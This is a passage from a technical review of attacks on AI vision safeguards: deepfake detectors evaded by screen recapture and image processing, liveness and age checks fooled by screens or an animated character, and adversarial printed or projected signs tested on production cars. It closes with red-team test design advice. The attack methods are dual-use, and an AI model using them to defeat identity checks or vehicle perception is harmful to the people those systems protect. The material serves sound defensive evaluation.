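Removing the moiré bands with software made detection worse, increasing the average loss from 10.1 to 14.7 points. Tariq and colleagues conclude that the software also removes the traces of the face swap. Some of the loss may also come from blur, resampling and noise in the screen recordings, which removing the bands can't repair. The test has no screen recordings without moiré, so it can't separate these effects.

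Training on recaptured videos worked better, at least for one detector, MAT, whose accuracy on compressed recordings rose from 66% to 92%. Two other detectors were already at about 96% and did not improve. The collection included only four monitors, none of them OLED, and two phones, so it is unclear whether the gain would carry over to other devices.

The team also added artificial moiré to videos in software, but this was a poor substitute for filming a screen. In a smaller comparison, the detector CADDM scored 73.0% on clean videos and 73.1% on real recordings, but 86.8% with one kind of artificial moiré. MAT lost 8 points on real recordings and 21 with the same artificial moiré.

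### Processing in software

*WildFakeToolBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tests ordinary image processing without a camera. The researchers collected advice from public websites, had a language model turn it into 156 small programs, and ran them on 105 AI-generated pictures. None of the programs was designed to target a particular detector.

A trial is one picture that the detector had originally caught. The attack succeeds if the detector calls the picture real after any of up to five versions of the processing:

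| Detector | Pictures caught at first | Success of the best program | Average over all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIDA-13B | 99 | 25.25% | 4.84% |
| FakeVLM | 101 | 45.54% | 3.22% |
| FakeShield | 64 | 46.88% | 11.60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72 | 66.67% | 21.87% |
| CommForensics | 48 | 95.83% | 21.77% |
| AIDE | 85 | 100% | 23.10% |

AIDE, which recapture hardly affected in RRDataset, did worst here. Resistance to one kind of change is therefore no guarantee against another.

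The success rates overstate what an attacker could achieve in a single attempt. If each version had an independent 20% chance of working, at least one of five would succeed 67% of the time. The researchers also picked the best program after seeing the results, which such an attacker could not do. The averages show that most programs had little effect. The test included no real pictures, so it can't show how many false alarms a stricter detector would raise.

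### A true signature on a picture of a screen

Another approach is to prove where real photographs come from instead of detecting fakes. A camera can use a secret key to compute a signature from the picture, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a signed pixel changes later, the check fails.

C2PA, the main standard for recording a file's origin and edits, attaches this information to the file and signs it. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the C2PA specifications guarantee only that software can detect tampering with this information and changes to certain parts of the file. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) adds that a valid signature does not make the signed statements true.

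A photograph of a screen can mislead without any false statement. The camera, the time and the pixels can all be genuine, and only the viewer's conclusion that the event took place is wrong. *On-Device Watermarking* (Kherraz, 2025) argues for signing in camera hardware but calls this problem a potential major flaw in the idea.

Apple introduced a stricter system, Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, describe the first signature as

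σ = Sign_K( R ‖ h )

R is the raw pixel data, h is a short code computed from the time and device information, ‖ joins the two, and K is a secret key that, according to Apple, never leaves the image sensor. The phone's security chip adds a second signature, and Apple's servers check both signatures before turning the raw data into a viewable picture. Because the sensor signs first, malicious software on the phone can't substitute a different image.

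All of these measures protect R after the light has reached the sensor. According to Tom's Guide's *iPhone 18 Pro's Reference Image mode*, one of Apple's requirements is that the picture faithfully shows what the sensor recorded. A photo of an AI-generated picture on a screen can meet this requirement, because the sensor did record the screen. The servers also calculate a confidence score for the sensor data, but Husain and Nguyen do not describe it as a test for recapture.

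### Telling a screen from a scene

Kherraz suggests storing depth data with the signed picture, which could reveal a photographed screen because a screen is flat. *Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025) combines readings from a phone's depth sensor with depth that a model estimates from the picture. If the picture shows a street that stretches away for 50 metres and the sensor measures a flat surface 40 centimetres away, the camera was pointed at a picture of a street. The system was about 95% accurate on an iPhone but only 74% accurate on a Samsung phone.

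*Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection* (2026) criticises an earlier approach that relies on a separate infrared sensor. It proposes using the dual-pixel sensors already in many phones, which record two slightly different views through one lens. In the paper's own tests, this method caught every recaptured picture and rejected no genuine ones.

Distance is likely to limit any method that compares two views. By the formula given earlier for Face ID, the shift between the views is f · b / z. If, for example, f is 3,000 pixels and b is 1 millimetre, a screen 40 centimetres away shifts by 7.5 pixels and a real street 50 metres away shifts by 0.06 pixels, so the two are easy to tell apart. A large projection 10 metres away shifts by only 0.3 pixels, which is much closer to the street's shift.

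Other software looks for signs of a screen in the photograph itself, such as moiré and softened edges. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recapture detector of this kind, built to stop people from forwarding photographs of private pictures in dating apps. It correctly classified 98.89% of 450 test pictures, half of which were recaptured, and wrongly blocked 1.78% of the genuine photographs.

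The test pictures came from the same collection of 3,000 as the training pictures, with the same kinds of phones and screens, so accuracy may be lower on other pictures or devices. The few recaptured pictures the detector missed showed high-quality OLED screens photographed almost head-on. Most of the collection was photographed at angles of 15° to 45°, which makes recapture easier to detect. Sood and colleagues have not yet validated the detector on prints or larger cameras.

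A more serious limit is the adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and plans for it. Park, Vilesov and colleagues produced signed photographs of fake pictures that fooled both recapture and deepfake detectors (*Chimera*).

Qing and colleagues use moiré as proof that a video is real. The speaker wears a badge made of two fine line patterns, one behind the other, with periods of 0.508 and 0.52 millimetres. By the formula above, the patterns produce bands about 22 millimetres apart. When the camera or the speaker moves, the two layers shift slightly against each other and the bands move about 42 times as far, so a 0.1 millimetre shift moves the bands about 4 millimetres.

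In a real video, the movement of the bands is proportional to the badge's own sideways movement in the picture, once software has corrected for rotation:

Δφ = ± ( 2π g / (p_r · f) ) · Δu

Δφ is the change in the bands' position within their cycle, Δu is the badge's movement in the picture, g is the gap between the layers, p_r is the period of the rear pattern and f is the camera's focal length. The distance to the badge cancels out. The checker does not need the values of g, p_r or f either, because they stay the same throughout a video and it only has to test whether Δφ and Δu rise and fall together.

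The correlation averaged 0.87 in real videos and 0.57 in AI-generated ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The test was hard because the generators worked from a real first frame and the team kept only the 92 most convincing of 321 attempts. Still, the two groups overlap. If both followed bell curves with the reported spreads, a cut-off halfway between the averages would reject about 14% of real videos and accept about 24% of AI-generated ones.

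Filming a generated video from a screen should not help a forger, because the bands on the badge already move wrongly before it is filmed. Qing and colleagues did not test this, and the screen's own moiré might interfere with the measurement. The method also requires that someone wear the badge and that the badge and camera move relative to each other. It would accept a real video in which software had replaced only the speaker's face, since the badge would be untouched.

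## A screen held up to a face camera, and the standard test for it

A detector of AI-generated pictures usually gets a finished file, but software behind a face camera can run checks while the person is still in front of the lens. It can measure distances, shine light on the face or prompt the person to move. Presentation attack detection, which companies usually call liveness detection, uses such checks to tell a live face from a photo, a screen or a mask.

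To unlock someone else's phone, an attacker needs a picture that resembles the owner and passes as a live face. The same applies to an online identity check, which compares the face with a passport photo. An age check estimates an age from whatever face appears, without matching it to a particular person, so an attacker who defeats liveness detection can use any adult's face, even an invented one.

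### What a screen lacks

Because a screen is flat and supplies its own light, it lacks several of the cues that a live face offers:

| Cue | Live face | Face on a screen | What the device needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Pores, hairs, fine shadows | Pixel grid, moiré, reflections in the glass | Any camera |
| Depth | The nose is closer than the ears | One flat surface | A depth sensor or two views |
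| Near-infrared | Skin reflects it | Glass with no face on it | An infrared lamp and camera |
| Movement on request | Follows the request | A photo cannot follow it, and a recording does so only by luck | Any camera |
| Changing light | Skin changes with it | The picture hardly changes | A lamp or screen that can flash |

Depth is hard to imitate on a flat surface. The dots that Face ID projects shift further on the tip of the nose than on the cheek, but on an upright screen they all shift by the same amount. Tilting the screen makes the shift grow evenly from one side to the other, but it does not reproduce the larger shift at the nose.

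Phone and computer screens give off almost no near-infrared light, which people can't see. An infrared camera therefore records the glass but not the face on the screen.

Changing light works in a similar way. Suppose a red flash from the phone adds 40 units to the red channel of a white surface. Skin that reflects half of the red light gains 20 units, while a face displayed on a screen gains about 1 if the glass scatters 2% of the light back. The phone can also flash colours in a random order, so that a recording made earlier cannot match the sequence.

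The cues that work with any camera are less reliable. Moiré appears or disappears depending on the camera's distance from the screen. Asking the person to blink or turn shows only that the face can respond, and an animated character can do that if somebody controls it. Age checks often have to rely on these weaker cues because they run on whatever phone or laptop the user owns.

### Counting the errors

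The international standard for testing these defences is ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose second edition ISO/IEC (2023) published in January of that year. It calls the object shown to the camera a presentation attack instrument, and treats instruments made in the same way as one species. Two error rates matter most:

- APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attacks with one species that the software accepts as genuine.
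- BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks.

Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 attacks on a product:

| Instrument | Attempts | Accepted as genuine | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photos | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Photos on a screen | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Videos on a screen | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Silicone masks | 50 | 15 | 30% |

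If the product also rejects 20 of 1,000 genuine users, its BPCER is 2%.

Across all four instruments, 24 of the 1,000 attacks succeed, an average of 2.4%. But an attacker with a silicone mask has a 30% chance of success and no reason to use a printed photo instead. The average also depends on which attacks the laboratory runs and how often. Another 4,000 attempts with printed photos, at the same error rate, would lower it to 0.9% without making the product any safer. The standard therefore calls for the success rate of the species that succeeds most often.

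Masks take more money and skill than photos, so the standard also takes into account attack potential, a measure of the effort an attack requires. If the masks belong in a higher class than the other instruments, the product's APCER is 2% for the lower class and 30% for the higher one.

A stricter threshold lowers APCER and raises BPCER, so neither rate means much alone. For example, a product that rejected everybody would have an APCER of zero.

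According to ID R&D, a company that sells liveness detection, the 2023 edition made a measure called RIAPAR mandatory. RIAPAR is the share of impostor attacks that get through the whole system, including the face comparison, plus the share of genuine users the system turns away. At one threshold, a system might let through 3% of attacks and turn away 5% of genuine users, for a RIAPAR of 8%. At a stricter threshold, it might let through 1% and turn away 12%, for a RIAPAR of 13%. A vendor that tightens its threshold just to pass the attack test would get a worse RIAPAR.

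### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers for NIST, the US standards institute. The algorithms received only stored colour pictures and videos, so they could not measure depth, use infrared light or prompt the person to move. The test suits a passport office that receives a photo from a shop, but it leaves out most of the cues in the table above.

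The test had about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations. All 82 algorithms checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for disguises meant to avoid recognition. NIST described only the types of attack that several developers could detect well. For the others, it published error rates but did not say what was used to carry them out.

The table shows the share of impersonation attacks that the algorithms missed when NIST set each one's threshold to reject 1% of genuine pictures. A trial is one still picture. The medians come from the full list of results, and the last two columns follow one algorithm each from ID R&D and Cyberlink:

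| Attack | Best of 82 | Median | ID R&D | Cyberlink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 82% | 2% | 1% |
| Photo on paper or a tablet, edges and hands visible | 0% | 40% | 0% | 1.6% |
| The same, zoomed in | 0.5% | 41% | 0.5% | 60% |
| Undisclosed, type 1 | 7% | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| Undisclosed, type 4 | 13% | 92% | 42% | 13% |
| Undisclosed, type 7 | 1.2% | 89% | 42% | 1.2% |

Of the 82 algorithms, four missed none of the 1,417 attacks that used photos on paper or a tablet, and 15 missed all of them. Ngan and colleagues call detection of this attack and of silicone masks well supported. That is true of the leading developers, but an algorithm picked at random would probably have done much worse.

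The best results in each row also come from different algorithms. Judged by its worst row, ID R&D's algorithm was the strongest of all 82, but it still missed 42% of two types of attack. Cyberlink's missed 60% of one type. But if NIST had pooled all the attack pictures in the table, Cyberlink's would have done better, missing about 13% compared with 25% for ID R&D's.

Cyberlink's jump from 1.6% to 60% suggests that its algorithm relied heavily on the visible edge of a tablet or the hands holding it. Ngan and colleagues write that zooming in raised errors across all algorithms, but their detailed results show that several improved, which is why the median hardly changed.

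An algorithm can score a miss rate of 100% and still catch most attacks at a slightly looser setting. One from iProov refused to process 1.6% of the genuine pictures. NIST counted every refusal as a rejection, so no threshold could bring the algorithm's BPCER down to 1%, and its miss rate was recorded as 100%. At a BPCER of 2%, it caught 99% of the photo and tablet attacks. Two algorithms from Yoti, which supplies age checks, refused about 39% of genuine pictures. Both were prototypes working on other people's photographs, so the results are weak evidence about a product that can ask the user for a better picture.

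Of the ten algorithms with the lowest miss rates on video, seven did better on video than on stills from the same sessions, two did equally well and one did worse. The comparison had only 79 attack videos, so a difference of one percentage point is about one video. Adding up the scores of four good algorithms helped more consistently than using video, and beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation.

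The developers submitted these algorithms in early 2023, so the error rates are a poor guide to 2026 products. The tools used in attacks have also changed. The screen attack NIST describes used a still photo on a tablet, not a face that moves when asked.

### What a certificate covers

The standard has no pass mark. Laboratories such as iBeta in the United States test products against it at several levels, with higher levels covering attacks that need more money, time and skill. Level 1 covers instruments that almost anyone could make, mainly printed photos and pictures on screens. Level 2 covers more elaborate ones, such as three-dimensional masks. A product with only a Level 1 certificate may never have been tested against a silicone mask.

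Even if none of 150 attacks with one instrument succeeds, the true success rate could still be 2%, since a product with that rate would block all 150 about 5% of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result also applies only to the version and settings that the laboratory tested, so the APCER may change if a service later loosens the threshold to please its users.

The largest omission is the injection attack, in which digital video enters the system without passing through the camera. ISO/IEC limits the standard to attacks at the capture device, and NIST also left injection out. Ngan and colleagues note that on personal devices, software may not easily tell a virtual camera from a physical one.

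Injected video has no pixel grid, glass or tablet edge, so an algorithm that catches every screen in laboratory tests could still accept injected video. Stopping it requires securing the device and the connection to give some assurance that the video comes from a real camera. A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers tests for injected video.

### A video-game character passes as an adult

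On 25 July 2025 the United Kingdom began enforcing age checks on services that carry pornography and other content harmful to children. Within days, users reported that the face checks on Discord and Reddit had accepted a video-game character as an adult. Warren confirmed this for both services in *Reddit and Discord’s UK age verification can be defeated* (The Verge), and PC Gamer confirmed it for Discord.

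The two checks, supplied by k-ID and Persona, both required movement, which the animated character could provide. PC Gamer thought this requirement did seem to block still pictures. Bluesky's check, supplied by Yoti, rejected the character when Warren tried it. One rejection is weak evidence, though, since a system that missed 40% of such attacks would still reject a single attempt 60% of the time.

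Persona replied that it had blocked "well over 99%" of these attempts. It did not explain in its statement how it counted them, and a successful attack looks like a genuine user in a company's records. Suppose 10,000 people try and the software stops 6,000 of them. If the company later discovers only 40 of the 4,000 who got through, it will calculate that it blocked 6,000 of 6,040 attempts, or 99.3%, when it actually blocked 60%. A laboratory avoids this problem because it knows which presentations are attacks.

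k-ID's best-documented reply concerns a different case. After the BBC reported that a teenager had got past an age check in Australia, k-ID called the account "extremely improbable" because its software can spot still images, according to Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation spoof VPN bypass claims called into question*. That may be so, but the British case involved a moving face.

Children had already told 404 Media that they used pictures of famous people to pass a k-ID check in a virtual-reality game (*Kids Say They're Using Photos of Trump and Markiplier*). In January 2025 Yoti had urged the British regulator, Ofcom, to require liveness detection wherever a service estimates age from a face (Biometric Update, *Yoti responds to Ofcom's guidance on age checks for porn sites*). Yoti sells liveness detection, but events supported its argument that children could easily fool a check without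 it.

Ofcom has since become stricter. In December 2025 it fined the operator of several pornography sites over £1 million for age checks without liveness detection, according to Biometric Update's *Age verification without liveness nets Belize porn site operator £1M Ofcom fine*. Some services still lacked liveness detection in July 2026, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance*. Ofcom also wants services to set a "challenge age" above the legal limit and require a second check for anyone who looks younger than that.

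These measures address only part of the problem. *Age assurance Ofcom publishes report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, says that Ofcom recommends liveness detection against still images and pre-recorded videos, but a character that moves on request is neither. A challenge age does not help much either if the face on the screen looks 50.

Reports of successful attacks have continued. In January 2026, Biometric Update's *Age verification expands in gaming* described videos of users fooling Persona's age check on the game platform Roblox. A month later, 404 Media's *Free Tool Says it Can Bypass Discord's Age Verification Check* covered a tool whose maker said it could pass Discord's check with a computer-generated man. Neither report gives a success rate.

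With so many checks, a strict threshold can wrongly reject a large number of genuine attempts. RPC's *Online Safety* reports that 32 services completed 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025, with face scans and photo ID the most common methods. If half of those had been face scans, a BPCER of 1% would have meant about 345,000 wrongly rejected attempts.

Discord now tries to scan fewer faces. EFF's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Discord said it would recognise most adults from data such as the age and activity of their accounts. It would ask the rest for a face scan or an identity document if they wanted full access. TechRadar's *Ofcom reveals age-check methods for UK social media ban* reports that in October Ofcom accepted face scans as one of four methods for a planned social media ban for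 under-16s, but considered them best as a secondary check. Ofcom did not consider account data sufficient proof that a user is at least 16. Biometric Update's *Ofcom identifies 4 age assurance methods as highly-effective for 16 year-olds* says the data can still help a service find users who have fooled its main check.

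## Printed attacks tried on commercial cars

These attacks use printed patterns, not light or filters. They are relevant because researchers have driven production cars past them, which shows how much of an attack's laboratory success carries over to a product. The researchers who developed the infrared attacks on traffic signs did not run this kind of test.

Many new cars read road signs with a camera behind the windscreen and show the result on the dashboard. A tester can see which sign the car has recognised, but manufacturers rarely publish the recognition model or the rules for when the dashboard displays a sign.

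### Two successes in thirty

The broadest comparison is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), by Ningfei Wang and colleagues. They reproduced published attacks on research models and tried them on four vehicle models, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Of the 30 combinations tested, 28 had no effect.

That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two figures measure different things. The first is the share of combinations that worked on a car. Papers on physical attacks more often report the share of frames that a research model gets wrong, and the attacker often designed the pattern on that same model. Some of the gap would therefore remain even if the cars' models were no harder to fool than the research models.

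Both successes came from the stop-sign function of one car, which the paper calls C2. Two of the six set-ups tried on this function fooled it in all three of their runs, and the other four failed. The often-quoted 100% success rate refers to the runs of the two successful set-ups. Three runs are also very few, since a set-up that works half the time would succeed three times in a row one time in eight.

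The average of 6.67% is therefore of little use to the owner of any particular car. A published pattern can fool C2's stop-sign function, while the other functions resisted the patterns tried on them.

### Signs that the car remembers

Ningfei Wang and colleagues suggest that many attacks fail because of sign memory. Once a car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past, even if the camera loses sight of it. This helps when a lorry briefly blocks the view. A tester can check for this memory by showing a car a sign, taking the sign away and watching whether the symbol stays on the dashboard.

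A hiding attack is harder against a car that remembers signs, because a single detection on the approach is enough for the car to store the sign. The attack has to work at every moment when the car would otherwise detect the sign. An appearing attack has to work only once, because the car then stores the false sign.

The paper turns this into two system-level metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. For a single drive with n detection moments, the rule comes to

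hidden = h₁ · h₂ · … · hₙ

appears = 1 − (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂) · … · (1 − aₙ)

Here h_i is 1 if the hiding attack works at moment i and 0 if it fails, and a_i is defined the same way for an appearing attack. The first result is 0 if any h_i is 0, and the second is 1 if any a_i is 1. The success rate is the average result over many drives.

Suppose a drive has ten independent moments. A hiding attack with a 90% chance of working at each moment hides the sign at all ten on 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of drives. An appearing attack with a 10% chance produces at least one false sign on 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of drives. The first attack still scores nine times as high as the second by the usual count of frames.

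Real frames are not independent. Two consecutive pictures show the same sign in the same light from almost the same place, so if an attack works in one it will probably work in the next. Clustering of this kind helps hiding attacks and hurts appearing attacks. The table shows this, along with two other departures from the simple example:

| Assumption about the ten moments | Hiding attack, 90% on average | Appearing attack, 10% on average |
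|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% of drives | 65% of drives |
| Five independent pairs, identical within each pair | 59% | 41% |
| All ten succeed or fail together | 90% | 10% |
| Independent, but one distance differs greatly from the rest | 9% | 91% |
| Independent, but the car stores a sign only after three detections in a row | 99% | 1% |

In the fourth row, the hiding attack has a 99% chance of working at nine distances and a 10% chance at the tenth. The average is still about 90%, but the car usually detects the sign at the tenth distance. For the appearing attack, the chances are 1% at nine distances and 90% at the tenth. Distance had effects this large in several of the tests on research models, so the fourth row may be as realistic as the second.

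The last row reverses the advantage. If a car waits for several detections before it stores a sign, it is easy to hide a real sign from it but hard to fool it with a false one. Applying the metrics to a car therefore requires knowing what counts as a detection in that car, which usually only the maker knows.

### Old results under the new count

When Ningfei Wang and colleagues re-scored earlier attacks with their own metrics, some of the results contradicted claims in the original papers. Kühr and colleagues' spinning infrared display shows how this can happen. It made the classifier VGG-16 misread the stop sign in about half the frames, averaged over the four distances, but nearly all of these errors came at 15 and 20 metres. A car that used this classifier and remembered the signs it detected would still have read the stop sign correctly before passing it, though perhaps too late to stop.

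Sign memory cannot fully explain the 28 failures. One of the four cars, C1, showed no memory, yet every attack on it failed. Memory also can't explain why the appearing attacks failed, because it should make them easier.

Another likely cause is that patterns transfer poorly between models. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* by pasting patterns into 1,000 street scenes and other photographs that contained no stop sign. An older pattern, developed on YOLOv3, made that model detect a stop sign in 98.6% of cases, but the rate on seven other detectors was between 0.5% and 20.4%. A car's own model is also a detector on which the pattern was not developed, so a low rate there is unsurprising.

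The study of the four cars tested only transferred attacks. Nobody adjusted a pattern after seeing how a car reacted, as a patient attacker with a car of the same model could. Four models are also a small sample of the market, and the sample is effectively smaller if any of them share a supplier's camera system, which readers can't check because the paper keeps the makers anonymous. The 6.67% is a fair estimate for attacks copied from a paper, but not for what a determined attacker could achieve.

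### A printed picture that cars took for a sign

Ma and colleagues then designed an appearing attack that transfers better. They repeatedly adjusted the inputs to a text-to-image generator so that a detector would report a chosen road sign in the picture. They also steered the search away from features that people would recognise, such as the word "STOP". The results resemble logos or street art. Of 121 people surveyed, 21% thought that one of these pictures showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign.

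The team first filmed the printed pictures outdoors from up to 30 metres away and ran the videos through a research detector. A trial is one frame:

| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

Ma and colleagues argue that sign memory would raise even the 47.8% to 100% over a whole drive, since one detection is enough. They inferred this from the metric and did not drive a production car past the false stop sign at night.

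Researchers tested the sign readers of two production cars from leading brands on a sunny afternoon. One car faced a false 5 km/h limit and the other a false "children crossing" sign, with the print either straight ahead or off to the side. Each car drove past ten times per scenario while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After every run, the team moved the car away from the site to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs.

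This only weakly supports the prediction that an appearing attack is easier than a hiding attack. The new pictures also transferred much better between research detectors than the older pattern did, so memory may explain little of the result. The team describes no drives past an ordinary poster of similar shape and colour, which would have shown how readily these two cars display signs that aren't there. A symbol on the display also doesn't show that the car would change speed.

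Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving in a simulator. The simulated car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs but never stopped for any of three older patterns. They explain that the detector recognised the older patterns only at short range, about 15 metres for one of them, which left the car too little time to react. A single detection therefore satisfies the metric but may come too late to affect the car.

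### The test from 2019

An earlier test on a real car succeeded much more often than the test of four models. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed limit signs so that a car would read a different limit. Since these signs are mostly black and white, the team limited the changes to shades of grey, which can pass for dirt or sun damage.

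They had no access to the car's model and expected fewer than 5% of their designs to fool it, so they looked for a cheap way to discard the failures. They showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed the screen from a range of angles and distances, and gave the photographs to a classifier that they had not used for the design. (The car itself could not do this job, because its sign reader works only while it is moving.) Each design got the score

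PASR = (views where the altered sign is misread and the clean one is read correctly) / (views where the clean one is read correctly)

Suppose the classifier reads the clean sign correctly from 25 of 28 angles and misreads the altered one from 24 of those 25. The score is 24/25 = 0.96. The other three angles don't count, because the classifier fails there even without an attack.

About 100 designs scored above 0.9. The team chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and placed them around a test track with clean signs. The car drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, in different lane positions and at different times of day, while the researchers recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network.

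Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did fooled it on almost every lap. But the printed signs had already passed a strict selection. If the same share of all the roughly 100 high-scoring designs would have fooled the car, about 40 of the original 1,500 would have worked, or 3%. The true share could be higher, because the television test may have discarded designs that would have fooled the car.

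These results also depend on how success is defined. Morgulis and colleagues counted a drive as a success if the car showed the speed limit they had aimed for, or if the sign reader froze for about a minute, which it unexpectedly did with some signs. They counted a drive as a failure if the car did not react to the sign at all, although a hiding attack would aim for that result.

The 2019 test involved one car, which may have little in common with current cars. Its method is still relevant because it shows what an attacker gains by screening many patterns before printing a few. The later study of four cars tried patterns from the literature and did not measure that gain.

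### Light aimed at commercial systems

Some of the older tests of projected images also used commercial systems. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* describes a drone that projected traffic signs, which a Mobileye 630 driver-assistance camera read from a moving car. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, published in 2020, a stop sign appeared for half a second in a digital billboard advertisement, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The same researchers made a Tesla brake by projecting a picture of a pedestrian onto the road.

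These were ordinary pictures of signs and people that a passer-by who noticed them would also have recognised. They work because the car does not check whether a stop sign is part of an advertisement. The half-second sign shows that a production car can act on a very brief detection.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 use light that carries no picture, but they provide less evidence of how a car's own software responds. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied the flashing lights of emergency vehicles after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They filmed a car with such lights through the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems, including a Tesla Model 3. A detector gave the car a score of 0.98 in one frame from the Tesla with the lights off, and 0.03 in another with the lights on.

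The scores rose and fell in time with the flashes, about 1.3 times a second, and the swings were widest in the dark. The colour or pattern of the lights also affected the scores. With a blue set, the detector Faster R-CNN gave the car a score of at least 0.9 in 90% of frames, while with a red and blue set the score fell below 0.4 in 20% of frames. Software that follows objects from frame to frame did not compensate for these drops.

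However, only the cameras were commercial. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector and ran the videos through open-source ones, so they warn that their results may not explain the crashes. The US road safety agency told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to flashing emergency lights.

In September 2026, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (*Lights, Camera, Attack*) tested the comma 3X, a complete commercial system that owners add to their cars to run OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. To capture scenes with bright and dark areas, many cameras take several pictures in quick succession with different exposure times and merge them. The attack exploits the assumption that the light stays the same between pictures. A pulse of light that falls mostly within one exposure makes the pictures inconsistent, and the merged result may be too dark,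 too bright or streaked.

The car was parked, with the lamp 3 metres in front of the camera. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object stood in the way. Under the pulsed light, it displayed neither. In the recorded video, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 of 100 frames, but a speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare around them.

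The missing path is the most interesting result, but its cause is unclear. In tests on separate cameras, Domeke and colleagues compared the pulses with steady light and with irregular flashes. A home security camera switched to its poor-visibility response in all ten trials with the pulses and in none of the ten trials with either control. They describe no such controls for the car test, so ordinary glare could also explain why the path disappeared from the display. They state that the test does not show that object detection or vehicle control failed.

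*TwinIR* (2026) describes near-infrared lasers aimed at the cameras of a self-driving vehicle, but the researchers built the vehicle themselves and drove it at no more than 10 km/h. No one yet knows how often infrared light on a sign would mislead a commercial car.

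## How to design a physical red-team test

A red-team test is an attack that the owner of a system orders or permits to find its weaknesses. The owner can watch the whole system respond and repeat the test after every change, while most researchers in the earlier cases could only guess what a car or a surveillance system would do with a model's output.

*Best practices in testing and reporting performance of biometric devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) distinguishes tests on stored data, tests with volunteers in a realistic setting, and tests of a working installation. A team can run them in that order, narrowing the options as it goes. The same order suits tests of physical attacks, where a team can search for failures in simulation, confirm them in the laboratory, and then repeat them in the field.

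### Define the failure and the attacker

In a car park, the failure that matters is an intruder reaching the cars without a guard getting an alarm. One missed frame is harmless if the next one triggers the alarm, so each trial should be one whole walk. System-level metrics for sign-reading cars count whole drives for the same reason. The test plan should define failure as something an observer can see and time, such as "no alarm within five seconds of the person crossing the line".

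The plan should also describe the attacker. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. It explains that white-box tests, which assume full knowledge of the system, are useful because they show the worst case. An owner can ask the maker for access to the model. If the maker refuses, the team has to search for attacks using a substitute model or the system's own outputs, and may underestimate what a better-informed attacker could do.

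The test plan should also include simple attacks, such as wearing a hood or carrying an umbrella in a car-park test. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that had left the detector's image model uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, and the attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of calculating a pattern.

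*Gathering Performance Data*, a set of training slides on testing security sensors, recommends choosing the required performance, the confidence level and the stopping points in advance. Otherwise a team may be tempted to stop as soon as the results look good.

### List the conditions and measure the baseline

A detection rate applies only to the conditions in which the team measured it. These are the main ones for a camera:

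| Condition | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | Infrared-cut filter in or out, type of lamp | A filter stopped the spinning infrared display completely |
| Brightness | Light level at the target, direction of the sun | Daylight drowned out most of the light-based attacks |
| Distance | Metres, and the target's size in pixels | One laser spot fooled a detector at 6 metres but not at 5 or 7 |
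| Angle | Sideways and vertical angles | High cameras failed to recognise many undisguised faces |
| Exposure | Exposure time, and whether the camera sets it | Long exposures blur the stripes from a flickering lamp |
| Lens and sensor | Model, focal length, resolution, any dirt or film | Six cameras recorded one scene at six levels of brightness |
| Screen type | Panel type, resolution, brightness | Deepfake detectors did worst on the monitors with the strongest moiré |
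| Motion | Speed of the target and the camera | At 50 km/h a car takes about a quarter as many pictures of a sign as at 13 km/h |

Three settings for each of the eight conditions would give 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. Mansfield and Wayman suggest sorting such factors into those to vary, hold constant, randomise or ignore. For a fixed camera, the team might vary brightness and distance, hold the lens constant and randomise the walking route.

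The team should then measure the system without an attack in every combination of conditions it plans to test. Kühr and colleagues ran this check with the lamps on their spinning display switched off. One classifier, trained on everyday pictures, made a non-negligible number of errors on the stop sign at 15 and 20 metres. With the lamps on, it misread every frame at those distances, but some of those errors might have happened without the attack.

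### Search for failures in simulation

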